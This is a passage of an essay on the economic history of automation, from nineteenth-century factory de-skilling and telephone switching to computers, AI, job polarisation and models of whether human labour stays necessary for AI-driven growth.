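If machines took over low-skill work first, the tasks that factory owners mechanised should have needed less skill than the ones they left alone. The 1899 data show almost no difference. Atack and colleagues matched 4,398 operations across hand and machine methods and classified the workers by occupation. Skilled manual workers had done 44 per cent of the hand work in operations that the factories went on to mechanise, and 42 per cent in those they did not. The comparison is rough, because a shoemaker counts as skilled even while doing an easy task, but it doesn't support the idea that machines moved from low-skill work to high.

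The workers who took over were much less skilled. Skilled and white-collar workers' share of working time fell from 44 per cent under hand production to 13 per cent under machine production, with each operation counted equally. Semi-skilled operatives did most of the rest.

To estimate how much of this de-skilling the machines themselves caused, Atack and colleagues used the verb in each hand task's description, such as "cutting" in "cutting out sock linings". By the late nineteenth century engineers knew how to power some of these actions but not others, regardless of what an individual owner preferred, and the verb strongly predicted whether a factory used power. They estimate that mechanisation accounted for only 16 per cent of the de-skilling. The division of labour accounted for considerably more. Even in operations without powered machinery, the skilled manual share fell from 42 to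 18 per cent.

This result exposes a problem with ranking jobs by training time. A shoemaker needed long training partly because he had to learn dozens of tasks and how they fitted together. Once an owner had split up the work, a new employee could learn one of those tasks quickly, so many parts of a high-ranking job would rank low on their own.

Industrialisation de-skilled work on the factory floor, but large firms also needed managers and clerks. The 1899 study hardly recorded these workers because they did not make the goods. It also probably overstates the loss of skill across manufacturing, since it compared the most modern factories with the most old-fashioned workshops.

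Lafortune, Lewis and Tessada (2019), in *People and Machines*, reach a compatible result from different data. They used immigration to identify changes in the literacy of the local workforce across US counties between 1860 and 1930, then measured how the amount of capital in manufacturing responded. Between 1860 and 1880 capital complemented both literate and illiterate workers, but illiterate workers more. After about 1890 it complemented literate workers and substituted for illiterate ones. Literacy is a crude measure that cannot distinguish a clerk from an engineer, but people usually acquired it before they started work, so it doesn't simply reflect the jobs they found.

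### When machinery began to favour education

*The Origins of Technology-Skill Complementarity* (Goldin and Katz, 1998) explains the reversal by dividing manufacturing into two kinds of work. Skilled people install and maintain the machines, and less skilled people use them to make the product. When factories replaced artisans' workshops, they added many jobs for less skilled machine operators. American gun makers, for example, used wood lathes to shape gun stocks that skilled woodworkers had fitted by hand.

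From the 1890s manufacturers increasingly made flour, soap, paper and cigarettes by continuous-process methods, in which raw materials go in at one end and finished goods come out at the other with little human handling. These methods removed many of the less skilled production jobs but still required machinists and mechanics, so skilled workers became a larger share of those who remained. Car making later went through a similar change. Craftsmen built the first cars, and then large numbers of less skilled workers replaced them on assembly lines such as the one Ford introduced in 1913. Robots later replaced many of those workers, while skilled crews stayed to look after the machines.

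Electricity also reduced the demand for common labourers, by helping manufacturers to automate the hauling and conveying of materials. Many factories automated this work after much of their craft work. Carrying materials needs hardly any training, so it should have been among the first work automated if machines simply took over jobs in order of skill.

Goldin and Katz support their account with data on schooling. Industries that used more capital per worker and more purchased electricity between 1909 and 1929 tended to employ better-educated manual workers in 1940. Among young men in manual manufacturing jobs, 43 per cent of those in petroleum refining had finished high school, compared with 11 per cent in cotton manufacturing. The 1940 census was the first national one to ask about education, so the schooling data come from a decade or more after the data on machinery. Some industries employed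 educated workers for other reasons. Watchmaking and jewellery still resembled craft work and used little capital, yet had more high-school graduates than average. The evidence therefore fits the explanation but does not prove that new machinery caused the whole change.

### The telephone operators

Connecting telephone calls by hand was among the most common jobs for young American women in the early twentieth century. Between 1920 and 1940, the telephone company AT&T installed mechanical switching in more than half of the US network. Operators had to hear a spoken request and respond to it, which no machine of the time could do. The new equipment didn't need to, because callers dialed the number themselves. As with the standard shoe sizes, automating the work involved changing what the customer did or received.

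AT&T automated telephone switching in different cities at different times. In *Answering the Call of Automation*, Feigenbaum and Gross (2024) used these differences to study how the change affected young women's employment. The method works only if the timing was unrelated to other local changes in demand for young women's work. Automation eliminated most of the operators' jobs, but it did not reduce the overall employment of later cohorts of young women. Employment grew in middle-skill clerical jobs and lower-skill service jobs, and some of this growth was in new kinds of work.

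The women who already worked as operators fared worse. Feigenbaum and Gross used genealogical records to follow them from one census to the next. A decade after a city's conversion, they were more likely to be in lower-paying occupations or no longer working. Many young women of the period left paid work anyway as they grew older and married, so only the difference from comparable women can be attributed to automation. The later cohorts had not yet chosen an occupation, so they could more easily enter growing ones.

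They fared much better than Britain's spinners, whose lost work many parishes had still not replaced sixty years later. Schneider considers spinning unusual because it employed so many people and its productivity rose so quickly. In neither case did workers simply move up to more skilled jobs as machines took over the simpler ones. Some of the work that replaced telephone operation was less skilled, and many spinners found no steady replacement.

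### What the record supports

By 1940 machines were doing many more kinds of work than in 1770, which gives some reason to expect them to take on more. But the order in which they took over work did not follow any ranking people could have made beforehand. Inventors mechanised cotton spinning about fifty years before flax spinning, although the spinners' skills were similar. Factory owners replaced craftsmen with operatives before they automated much of the carrying. The timing depended on whether engineers could power a particular action, what the labour cost, and whether a business could reorganise the work or change the product to avoid the difficult part.

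None of these machines did research, so the period offers no direct evidence that machines will take it over. It does undermine the assumption that research must be automated last because it takes the longest training. A researcher's job, like a shoemaker's, may contain tasks that are easy to automate once someone separates them from the rest. It may also contain tasks that look minor but that people keep doing for a long time, as they did with sorting leather.

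## Which work computers and AI have taken over since 1950

Electronic computers could carry out any procedure a programmer could write down, which extended automation from physical work to calculation and record-keeping. In the 1940s "computer" was still a job title. A skilled person with a desk calculator needed about twenty hours to work out a one-minute artillery trajectory, while the US Army's ENIAC, unveiled in 1946, needed thirty seconds. People still worked as computers into the 1960s. Before his orbital flight in 1962, the astronaut John Glenn asked one of them, Katherine Johnson, to check the electronic computer's figures by hand.

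In 1959 Bank of America began to use ERMA, a system that read account numbers in magnetic ink on cheques and did the bookkeeping that clerks had done. Two years later General Motors put the first industrial robot, Unimate, to work lifting hot metal castings. Machines took on calculating trajectories, which requires years of mathematical schooling, and lifting castings, which requires almost none, within about fifteen years of each other. Both tasks consisted of steps that hardly varied.

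Computers later beat champions at expert games. In May 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, by examining about 200 million positions a second and scoring each with a formula that its engineers had tuned with help from grandmasters. The same approach failed at Go because nobody could write a good scoring formula. AlphaGo, a program from the AI company DeepMind, beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in March 2016. It had learned from records of human games and from playing against itself, so it didn't need Go masters to explain how they judged a position, which they still couldn't fully do.

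In 1954 IBM and Georgetown University demonstrated a program that translated more than sixty Russian sentences using a vocabulary of 250 words and six grammar rules. Its makers expected to solve machine translation within a few years, but decades of adding rules never produced good translations. In 2016 Google moved its translation service to a neural network that had learned from huge numbers of sentences paired with human translations. Human judges found about 60 per cent fewer errors in its output than in that of the previous system. In November 2022 OpenAI released ChatGPT, which could draft many kinds of text. Noy and Zhang (2023) gave 453 professionals short writing tasks such as press releases. Those who could use ChatGPT finished about 40 per cent faster, and graders rated their work 18 per cent better.

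Programming changed even faster. AI performance on software engineering benchmarks rose from 4.4 per cent in 2023 to 71.7 per cent in 2024, according to figures cited in *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026). In September 2025 an OpenAI system solved all twelve problems from the world finals of the main university programming contest, where the best human team solved eleven. By 2026 AI was writing most of the AI companies' own code.

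Computers entered research mathematics in 1976, when Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used one to check the many cases in their proof of the four-colour theorem, though people still supplied the ideas. In July 2025 systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each scored 35 out of 42 on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad problems, enough for a gold medal. The setters of olympiad problems already know the answers, so original results are better evidence about research. In May 2025 Google DeepMind announced that its AlphaEvolve system had found a way to multiply two 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers in 48 multiplications, one fewer than Volker Strassen's 1969 method. In January 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and a proof system called Aristotle settled one of the many problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Terence Tao, a leading mathematician, judged that AI had solved it more or less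 autonomously, but cautioned that specialists had given many of Erdős's problems little attention.

### The routine-task model

The economists David Autor, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane explained the early part of this sequence in *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change* (2003). They separated routine from non-routine tasks, and cognitive from manual ones. Bookkeeping is routine and cognitive, while repetitive assembly is routine and manual. Legal writing and medical diagnosis are non-routine cognitive tasks, and cleaning and truck driving are non-routine manual ones. In their account, computers replace people in routine tasks, complement them in non-routine cognitive tasks, and do little to help or replace cleaners.

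The model behind the argument has a single equation for output, *Q*:

*Q = (L<sub>R</sub> + C)<sup>1−β</sup> L<sub>N</sub><sup>β</sup>*

Here *L<sub>R</sub>* is routine labour, *C* is computer capital, *L<sub>N</sub>* is non-routine labour, and *β* is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the importance of non-routine work. Routine labour and computers add together, so either can replace the other, and competition forces the routine wage down to the price of computers that do the same work. If *β* is one half and the price of those computers halves, the routine wage also halves. Firms then use four times as much routine input for each unit of non-routine labour, nearly all of it from computers, and this doubles the non-routine wage. Workers who can move to non-routine tasks therefore do so.

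Clerks and machine operators earned middling wages, so the model predicts job losses in the middle of the wage scale rather than at the bottom. Data from sixteen western European countries fit this prediction. Goos, Manning and Salomons (2014) found that the middle-paid group of occupations saw its share of total employment fall by about nine percentage points between 1993 and 2010, while the shares of the lowest-paid and highest-paid groups both rose. Economists call this pattern *job polarisation*. It is hard to reconcile with the idea that machines take over the least skilled work first and then move up, because bookkeepers lost work while cleaners and carers kept theirs.

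The model of routine and non-routine work fits recent AI less well. Its examples of non-routine work include legal writing and forming hypotheses, and language models now do at least some of both. Autor, Levy and Murnane were right that nobody could write down the rules for these tasks, but machine learning doesn't need written rules, because a network can learn patterns from examples even if no expert has put those patterns into words.

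### Moravec's paradox and the flooded landscape

The roboticist Hans Moravec observed in *Mind Children* (1988) that computers could match adults at intelligence tests or draughts far more easily than they could match a one-year-old at perception and movement. He attributed this difference, now known as Moravec's paradox, to evolution, which has refined sight and movement in animals over hundreds of millions of years. These abilities feel effortless as a result, although they require enormous computation. Abstract reasoning evolved recently, and in his view people find it hard mainly because they are not very good at it.

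Moravec's 1998 essay *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* compares human abilities to a landscape and computers to a rising flood. Arithmetic and rote memory lie in the lowlands, chess and theorem proving in the foothills, and locomotion, hand-eye coordination and social interaction on the peaks. Computers had already replaced human calculators and record clerks, and he expected the flood to cover the peaks within another half-century.

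Height in this landscape represents how hard a task is for a machine, and Moravec had a partly independent way to measure it. He estimated how much computation the retina does by comparing its function with computer vision, then scaled the estimate up to the whole brain. This implied that abilities that use a lot of nervous tissue, such as vision and movement, would need far more powerful computers than arithmetic does.

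The slow progress of robots supports his view. In 2023, GPT-4 passed the American bar examination, for which lawyers train for years, but no robot on the market could tidy an unfamiliar kitchen, a chore most teenagers can do. Computers have taken over some driving, a non-routine manual task in the 2003 model, but only in limited areas. Waymo, Google's sister company, opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, after more than a decade of work.

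Other parts of Moravec's map match the record poorly. He placed theorem proving beside chess, but machines won gold at the mathematical olympiad 28 years after Deep Blue's victory, and learned to translate and write essays in between. He put social interaction among the abilities machines would reach last, yet language models hold fluent conversations while robots still struggle with housework. Social interaction includes both chatting by text and comforting a patient, and machines can learn to do one long before the other. The map is useful for comparing broad kinds of ability, but forecasting the automation of research would require a much more detailed one.

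### Attempts to measure the climb

Several economists have tried to trace the order of automation by comparing patents with job descriptions. In *Technology, Vintage-Specific Human Capital, and Labor Displacement*, Kogan, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2019) selected patents from 1850 to 2010 that differed from earlier ones and influenced later ones. They then measured each occupation's exposure by how closely the patents' text resembled its tasks. Glass workers, for example, were highly exposed in the early 1900s, when a patent appeared for making glass sheets by machine. Employment and wages tended to fall after exposure rose, which suggests that the method mostly picks up labour-saving inventions.

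Before 1980 these inventions were consistently associated with physical tasks. Later ones became more closely related to cognitive tasks, partly because more of the breakthrough patents concerned computers and electronics. This is the best long-run evidence that machines have moved towards mental work, but it shows them extending to a wider range of tasks more than progressing to more skilled ones. Physical tasks remained highly exposed throughout, whether routine or not, and interpersonal tasks had low exposure in every period.

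In *Technology and Labor Displacement*, Kogan, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2023) later used US earnings records from 1978 to 2016 to distinguish the effects of technologies that resemble an occupation's routine tasks from those that resemble its non-routine tasks. Exposure to the routine-task technologies, which save labour, was highest among middle earners, as the polarisation research would predict. These technologies lowered earnings in both manual and office jobs, for workers with and without a college degree. Technologies related to non-routine tasks increased employment and raised the pay of new entrants, but lowered the earnings of older and better-paid workers already in the job. Expertise can therefore lose value even when a technology complements the occupation as a whole, because the new tools require different skills.

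Webb (2019) used a similar comparison of texts in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on the Labor Market* and found that low-wage jobs were most exposed to robots, middle-wage jobs to software and high-wage jobs to AI. Robots and business software spread during the same decades, so the finding doesn't show that automation reached low-wage jobs before middle-wage ones. The AI patents Webb studied also predate the language models that brought AI into most offices. His finding about high-wage work was still a better guide than most forecasts of the time. Muro, Whiton and Maxim (2019) noted in *What jobs are affected by AI* that those forecasts consistently predicted automation would hit the least well-off hardest.

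Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford University wrote the best known of these studies, *The Future of Employment* (2013). With help from machine-learning researchers, they judged whether computers could automate each of 70 occupations, then trained a statistical model to extend those judgements to 702. The model used nine measures of supposed obstacles to automation, such as manual dexterity, originality and persuasion. They estimated that 47 per cent of American employment was at high risk of automation, "perhaps" within a decade or two.

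The second decade runs until 2033, so the headline figure could still prove right as a claim about what machines could do. The ranking of occupations already looks poor. Frey and Osborne gave restaurant cooks a 96 per cent chance of automation and waiters 94 per cent, compared with about 4 per cent for writers and software developers and 5 per cent for mathematicians. Restaurants still employ cooks and waiters in large numbers, while programs write prose, software and proofs. Frey and Osborne treated originality as a barrier to automation and gave too little weight to the difficulty of handling objects in a crowded kitchen.

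Eloundou and colleagues (2023), in *GPTs are GPTs*, found a largely opposite pattern. They called a task exposed if a language model could at least halve the time a person needs for it without loss of quality. Human raters and GPT-4 rated each occupation's tasks by this test. The middle estimate gave full weight to tasks for which the model alone was enough and half weight to those that needed additional software. They concluded that about 80 per cent of American workers had at least a tenth of their tasks exposed, and that exposure generally rose with wages.

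Researchers have since tested these judgements about what might be possible against records of actual use. Handa and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) matched millions of conversations with its model Claude to occupational tasks. Computer and mathematical work accounted for 37 per cent of the conversations, far more than its share of employment. Use was low in the worst-paid occupations, peaked in fairly well-paid ones, and was low again in the very best-paid, partly because these include surgeons, who work with their hands. Claude's users are unusually likely to be programmers, so Anthropic's records overstate coding's share of AI use.

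### Young workers in 2026

If AI now does high-skill office work, some effect should eventually appear in employment. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen looked for one in the payroll records of several million American workers, using the exposure ratings of Eloundou and colleagues. They found no general loss of jobs between November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and June 2026. Employment grew by about 6 per cent across their sample and by about 4 per cent in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI.

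Employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 per cent in the two-fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and rose by about 10 per cent in the rest. Their employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with the rest. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap. The gap among young workers came from reduced hiring, since those in exposed occupations did not lose or leave their jobs more often than before.

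The details suggest that AI played some part. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues used Anthropic's records to separate occupations where people delegate tasks to Claude from those where they work alongside it, only delegation predicted fewer young workers. Entry-level employment also grew more slowly in occupations that rely on codified knowledge, the kind a textbook can teach. After they accounted for education, this pattern was no longer significant and their main regression estimate halved. Something else may have hurt graduates, or AI may hurt them because it substitutes for what they learned. In national survey data up to 2024, the gap is only about 2 percentage points, compared with 13 in the payroll sample over a similar period, and the survey estimate is too imprecise to exclude zero.

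Remote work is the main rival to AI as an explanation for the fall in junior hiring. Managers find it harder to supervise and teach beginners at a distance, and the occupations most suited to remote work are largely the ones most exposed to AI. *The Broken Ladder* (Lambert and Schindler, 2026) examined 243 million hires and 407 million job advertisements in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia. Taken separately, AI exposure and remote-work exposure each predicted a fall of around 5 percentage points in the junior share of hires by 2025. When the same regression included both, the effect of remote work remained and the effect of AI shrank sharply, often becoming indistinguishable from zero. The Harvard economist David Deming also says in OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder to get a job* (2026) that junior hiring began to decline about six months before ChatGPT's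 release.

That timing is difficult to explain with AI alone. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues found an AI effect after adjusting for remote work, including when they followed Lambert and Schindler's method as closely as their data allowed. Remote work also doesn't obviously explain why employment would fall where people delegate tasks to AI but hold up where they collaborate with it. The two teams used different data and measured different outcomes, and neither result establishes the cause.

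Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, studied unemployment in June, July and August 2026, when a new class of American graduates entered the job market. Recent graduates' unemployment did not jump relative to earlier summers, and it did not rise significantly compared with that of older graduates or young people without degrees. The result held when they also counted people who wanted a job but weren't actively looking. They found some sign of higher unemployment in occupations suited to remote work.

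This null result and the 19 per cent gap can both be true, because a graduate who fails to find work as a programmer and becomes a teacher widens the gap without adding to unemployment. British figures suggest a similar mixture. FE News' *Graduate Job Prospects Shaped more by the Economy and Public Sector Funding than AI* (2026) reports survey data that show no widespread displacement of graduates, but some of the largest declines were among coders, management consultants and graphic designers. Recruitment rose in accountancy, financial analysis and law, which are also heavily exposed to AI.

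Employment is an indirect measure of what machines can do, because firms take time to adopt new tools and cheaper work can attract more customers. The evidence from 2026 suggests that AI has probably begun to replace some beginners' work in skilled occupations, but the size of the effect is uncertain. This evidence can't show how close machines are to doing a researcher's whole job.

### Rules, data and cheap checking

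The skill a job requires, whether measured by training or by pay, is a poor predictor of when computers took it over after 1950. For the first forty years or so, a much better predictor is whether the work could be written down as explicit rules. This explains why calculation, bookkeeping and repetitive factory work were automated early while people continued to do the cleaning. It also partly explains chess, though Deep Blue needed expert advice and great speed as well as the rules of the game. After about 2010 it explains little, since computers took on translation even though decades of attempts to write rules for it had not had much success.

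The next advances came partly because neural networks had many examples to learn from. Translators had left millions of sentences paired with their translations, and the internet held vast amounts of prose and code. No comparable archive records the forces in a cook's fingers, which helps to explain why robots lag. But data can't be the whole explanation, because AlphaGo Zero became a superhuman Go player without any human games, and AI has learned to solve olympiad problems even though there are far fewer solved examples of them than newspaper articles.

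Computers can quickly check results in Go, programming and mathematics. They can score a finished game, run tests on code or verify each step of a formal proof, so an AI system can make millions of attempts and learn from those that succeed. This explains why AI learned to do competition mathematics, which few people can do at all, so soon after ordinary writing. Robots usually can't make so many attempts, even when success is easy to recognise. A person can see at once whether a plate is clean, but every real attempt at washing one takes time and some break the plate. Simulated attempts are faster and break nothing, but simulators reproduce contact and friction imperfectly.

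The most defensible rule is that a task becomes a candidate for automation when engineers have an explicit procedure, many examples or an easy way to score attempts, and that scoring matters most for exceeding the best people rather than imitating typical ones. None of the three is necessary for every kind of work. Essays, for instance, are hard to score automatically, and machines first learned to write passable ones from examples. Such a rule is easy to fit to a dozen past cases, so it deserves less confidence than a successful forecast.

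If AI research follows the same pattern, automation should advance fastest where a computer can score the result, such as how fast code runs. It should advance more slowly where people must judge how a training method performs at full scale or whether a research direction is valuable, which can stay unclear for years. A laboratory can speed up some of these judgements by finding small experiments that predict the results of large ones, much as shoe factories redesigned their shoes to avoid the parts that machines could not do.

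## Why people kept work after machines took their tasks

Machines have taken over an enormous amount of work since 1770, yet most adults in rich countries still have jobs. Whether people keep jobs, whether they keep good wages, and whether progress would slow sharply if they stopped working are three separate questions. Some people confuse them when they doubt an intelligence explosion on the grounds that workers have always found something left to do and researchers presumably will too.

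The need for human workers could stop an intelligence explosion only if AI research in particular depends on them. If every adult had a well-paid job as a nurse or a waiter while machines did all the research, AI could still improve as fast as the machines could improve it. Workers' pay often doesn't reflect how necessary they are. Fruit pickers earn little although the harvest depends on them, and the economy would grow just as fast without a famous violinist, despite her high pay.

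### Machines rarely take over a whole occupation

*How Computer Automation Affects Occupations* (Bessen, 2016) examines what had happened by 2010 to the 271 occupations in the 1950 US census. Many had disappeared, some because customers no longer wanted the service (boarding-house keepers) and some because a new technology made it obsolete (telegraph operators). Bessen attributes only the disappearance of elevator operators largely to automation. Over those sixty years, machines took over tasks in many occupations, but almost never all the tasks in one. Frey and Osborne's panel had judged 37 occupations, including accountants and couriers, fully automatable with the technology of 2013. Bessen noted three years later that none of them had been completely automated.

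Partial automation can increase employment. During the nineteenth century, machines removed 98 per cent of the labour needed to weave a yard of cloth, yet the number of weaving jobs rose because cloth became so cheap that people bought far more of it. But the new jobs were in factories and did little to help the hand weavers.

Counting occupations understates job losses, because an occupation stays on the census list even if most of its workers have gone. Farming employed 41 per cent of American workers in 1900 and 2 per cent in 2000, but "farmer" is still an occupation. Bessen treats the loss of most telephone operators' jobs as one occupation replacing another, because there are now more receptionists.

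His count is therefore good evidence that most occupations keep some human workers. It also suggests that the last few tasks in an occupation tend to resist automation, which would matter a great deal if it were true of AI research. But part of the reason may be that automating those tasks is seldom worth the expense. A business that automates the last tenth of a clerk's work saves only a tenth of her wage, whereas a laboratory has a far stronger motive to automate the last tenth of its research, because that tenth limits all the rest.

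### New tasks

Economists usually explain the survival of jobs with a model that *Automation and New Tasks* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2019) uses to interpret American data. In this model, automation moves tasks from people to machines (the *displacement effect*), and the invention of new tasks that people do better than machines counteracts this (the *reinstatement effect*). Automation also makes production cheaper, which increases total output and therefore demand for the tasks people still do.

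Suppose production consists of 100 tasks that each receive the same share of spending, and people do 60 of them. Workers receive 60 per cent of all income. If machines take over ten of their tasks, the workers' share falls to 50 per cent, and total wages fall unless output rises by at least a fifth. Ten new tasks for people would raise their share only to 60 out of 110, or about 55 per cent, because machines would still do the other 50. Workers would need 25 new tasks in total to recover their old share.

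Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that displacement and reinstatement nearly cancelled between 1947 and 1987, each changing the demand for labour by just under half a per cent a year. Over the next thirty years, displacement rose to about 0.7 per cent a year while reinstatement fell to about 0.35. They inferred these figures from industry data on employment, wages and output, without observing tasks directly, so the size of each effect depends on their model. The direction is consistent with the fall in the share of American income that goes to workers, which has dropped by about six percentage points since the early 2000s.

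*New Frontiers* (Autor, Chin and colleagues, 2024) looked for new tasks in the index of job titles that officials keep for each census. Officials add a title once enough people write it on their forms. By comparing successive editions from 1940 to 2018, the paper estimated that about 60 per cent of American workers in 2018 had job titles added since 1940. The share was 74 per cent among professionals and 46 per cent in production work.

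The estimate is rough, because the index doesn't record how many people hold each title. The researchers assumed that if a tenth of an occupation's titles were new, a tenth of its workers did new work. Autor, Chin and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes New Work Different from More Work?*, acknowledge that this treats employment in a new title as reaching its full level immediately, when it probably builds up gradually and sometimes fades. Some new titles also describe existing activities. "Sommelier", for example, entered the index in 2010, long after people had begun to advise diners on wine.

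The source of the new job titles matters more for the future. Using patents, Autor and colleagues distinguished inventions that improve what an occupation produces, such as a better solar cell for electricians to install, from inventions that do the workers' tasks for them. Only the first type led to new job titles, and the second reduced employment in the occupations concerned. New work has appeared alongside automation for eighty years, but automation did not produce it, and nothing in the record guarantees that new work will keep up with automation.

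In their 2026 paper, Autor and colleagues find that people in new kinds of work earn more than similar people in older kinds, and that this premium is largest for the newest work and shrinks as the expertise spreads. They attribute the premium to the scarcity of people who know how to do the work. If an AI system could learn a new task as quickly as the first workers did, the expertise might never be scarce.

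This history gives some support to the claim that people remain necessary for progress. New technologies, including AI, have repeatedly needed experts who didn't exist before, and the census added the job title "artificial intelligence specialist" in 2000. But those experts were necessary because no machine could learn their work. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) models what happens to wages as machines take on ever more complex tasks. If there is always enough work for people that is more complex than machines can do, wages may rise forever. If human tasks have a maximum complexity and machines reach it, wages collapse. Records of past job titles can't settle which case applies, because people would have found plenty of new work up to now in both cases.

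### Bank tellers after the cash machine

Autor (2015) argued in *Why Are There Still So Many Jobs?* that automating some of a worker's tasks usually makes the others more valuable. An excavator makes a builder who can drive it much more productive, but doesn't help one who can only use a shovel. Workers gain most when the remaining tasks are essential, when few other people can do them, and when customers buy much more as the price falls.

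Bessen's best-known example is the bank teller. In 2011 President Obama cited cash machines as one way businesses had learned to manage with fewer workers. Conversable Economist's *ATMs and a Rising Number of Bank Tellers* (2015) disputed this with Bessen's figures, which show that the number of American tellers rose slightly as the machines spread, from about 500,000 in 1980 to 550,000 in 2010. Each branch needed fewer tellers to handle cash, which made branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more. The remaining tellers spent more of their time selling loans and credit cards. Fortune (2026) still uses the period from 1980 to 2010 to suggest that AI may threaten jobs less than people fear.

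But the number of bank branches peaked in 2010 at more than 90,000 and has since fallen by roughly 20,000, according to the Richmond Fed. Brookings' *Not all robots take your job, some become your co-worker* counted 472,000 tellers in 2018. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 339,200 in 2025, 28 per cent fewer, and projects a further fall of 13 per cent by 2035. Teller job postings have dropped by almost two-thirds, according to Burning Glass Institute's *The Case of the Vanishing Teller*.

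The cash machine took over one of the teller's tasks, but customers still had reasons to visit a branch. Banking by phone removed most of those reasons. Tellers' friendly conversation and advice had become more valuable, but phone banking didn't need to match either, because customers who never came in no longer used those services. Teller employment was stable for thirty years, long enough for someone who started in 1980 to work until retirement, but no one could have predicted the later decline from that record. As late as 2016, Bessen wrote that teller employment had grown by 2 per cent a year since 2000, faster than the labour force as a whole.

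### Comparative advantage and the price of a chip-hour

People may still have work even if machines become better than them at every task, because a machine doing one task can't do another at the same time. This is the principle of comparative advantage, which the economist David Ricardo used in 1817 to explain why a country gains from trading even with a rival that makes everything more cheaply. The economist Noah Smith applied it to AI in a 2024 essay, *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*. Benzell and Fradkin's *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?* describes a version in which people are like ants beside a superior AI, but the AI might still gain from trading with them because its time has other uses.

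The effect on wages depends on the price of computing. Imagine that one hour of a chip's time costs $1 and does 10 hours of care work. Care by machine then costs $0.10 an hour, so nobody will pay a human carer more than that for the same service. Now suppose AI laboratories want chips for research so badly that they bid the price of a chip-hour up to $1,000. Care by machine costs $100 an hour, and a carer can charge anything up to $100. In general,

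*highest possible wage = price of a chip-hour ÷ hours of human work that a chip-hour replaces*

The machine is equally good at care work in both cases. The carer's wage can be a thousand times higher in the second case only because the chips can be used for something much more valuable.

Such wages will last only under several conditions. Chips have to remain scarce. If a chip-hour sells for $1,000 and costs $1 to supply, companies will build chips as fast as they can, and the price will fall towards $1 unless they run short of something such as energy or suitable land. Better software must also not cut the computing needed for care faster than the price of computing rises. If one chip-hour came to do 1,000 hours of care work instead of 10, the ceiling on the wage would drop from $100 to $1. There must be enough demand for human carers, since the formula gives only a ceiling and competition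 between job-seekers can push pay well below it. Finally, living costs must not rise too far. If demand from data centres pushes up the price of electricity and land, and therefore of food and housing, $100 an hour may not buy much.

Comparative advantage can preserve jobs and, under these conditions, good wages, but it does not make people necessary for progress. The carer in the example earns $100 an hour because machines are doing such valuable research, so high wages would be compatible with an intelligence explosion and might even result from one.

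### The comparison with horses

In 1983 the economist Wassily Leontief predicted that people would lose their place as the most important factor of production, just as farm horses lost theirs to tractors. Horses are a useful comparison because their numbers kept rising for decades after steam engines appeared. *Will Humans Go the Way of Horses?* (Brynjolfsson and McAfee, 2015) reports that the number of horses and mules in the United States grew sixfold between 1840 and 1900, to more than 21 million. Railways carried goods between towns, and horses hauled them to and from the stations. Then engines became small enough to do that work too, and by 1960 only about 3 million horses and mules were left.

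Comparative advantage implies that trade will be worth something to both sides, but not that either side will earn enough to live on. Horses kept a comparative advantage in some work even as tractors replaced them. A farmer in 1950 whose tractor was busy could still have used a horse to pull a cart. But a horse needs feed, stabling and care, and once tractors were cheap, its work was worth less than the cost of keeping it. At their peak, horses and mules ate the produce of about a quarter of American cropland, which farmers could put to other uses after they switched to tractors.

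Leontief's prediction has not come true in more than forty years. American employment has grown by over half since he made it, and was still rising in mid-2026 even in the occupations most exposed to AI. This record is weaker evidence against him than it seems, because horses were also more numerous than ever in 1900, before machines replaced them.

A better reply is that people, unlike horses, can learn new work. Many farmhands became mechanics when the car arrived. This difference explains much of the past two centuries, but it helps only as long as people learn the new work before machines do. Brynjolfsson and McAfee stress a different contrast, that people, unlike horses, own property and can vote. A person whose labour is worth nothing could therefore live on dividends or public payments. This is a good reason to think that people could prosper without wages, but it doesn't show that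 their work would still be needed.

### Restrepo's "We Won't Be Missed"

In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) analyses an economy in which computers can do every kind of work with a finite amount of computing, and the total amount of computing grows without limit. He divides work into two kinds. Output can't keep rising unless the supply of *bottleneck work* rises too or its price climbs without limit. He suggests energy production, logistics and science as examples. *Supplementary work* is valuable, but the economy can keep growing even if the supply of this work stays the same. Crafts, hospitality and live performance may be supplementary, and Restrepo thinks academic economics may be too.

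He proves that machines eventually do all kinds of bottleneck work, even though comparative advantage seems to suggest that people would specialise in some essential work and machines in the rest. The number of people is roughly fixed while computing keeps growing, so if only people did one essential kind of work, it would become ever scarcer relative to everything else. Its price would rise until using computers for it became profitable. People could still do it alongside the machines, but growth would no longer depend on their work.

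In the simplest case, where all work is bottleneck work, output becomes

*Y = A (Q + H)*

where *Q* is the amount of computing, *H* is the amount of computing it would take to replace all human work, and *A* converts computing into output. Before AI, people and computers need each other, and the lack of either holds the other back. In this equation they simply add up. If *Q* is a thousand times larger than *H* and everybody stops working, output falls by about a tenth of one per cent.

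In Restrepo's model, people can keep jobs because it may never be worth using scarce computing for some supplementary work. Their wages stay above zero but can't exceed the cost of the computing that would replace them, the same limit that applied to the carer. People do, however, stop being necessary. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, summarise the result as economic growth decoupling from human labour. Restrepo extends the result to science, where machines take over every essential task and growth depends on how fast computing expands. He doesn't conclude that an explosion must follow, because his model takes the growth of computing as given.

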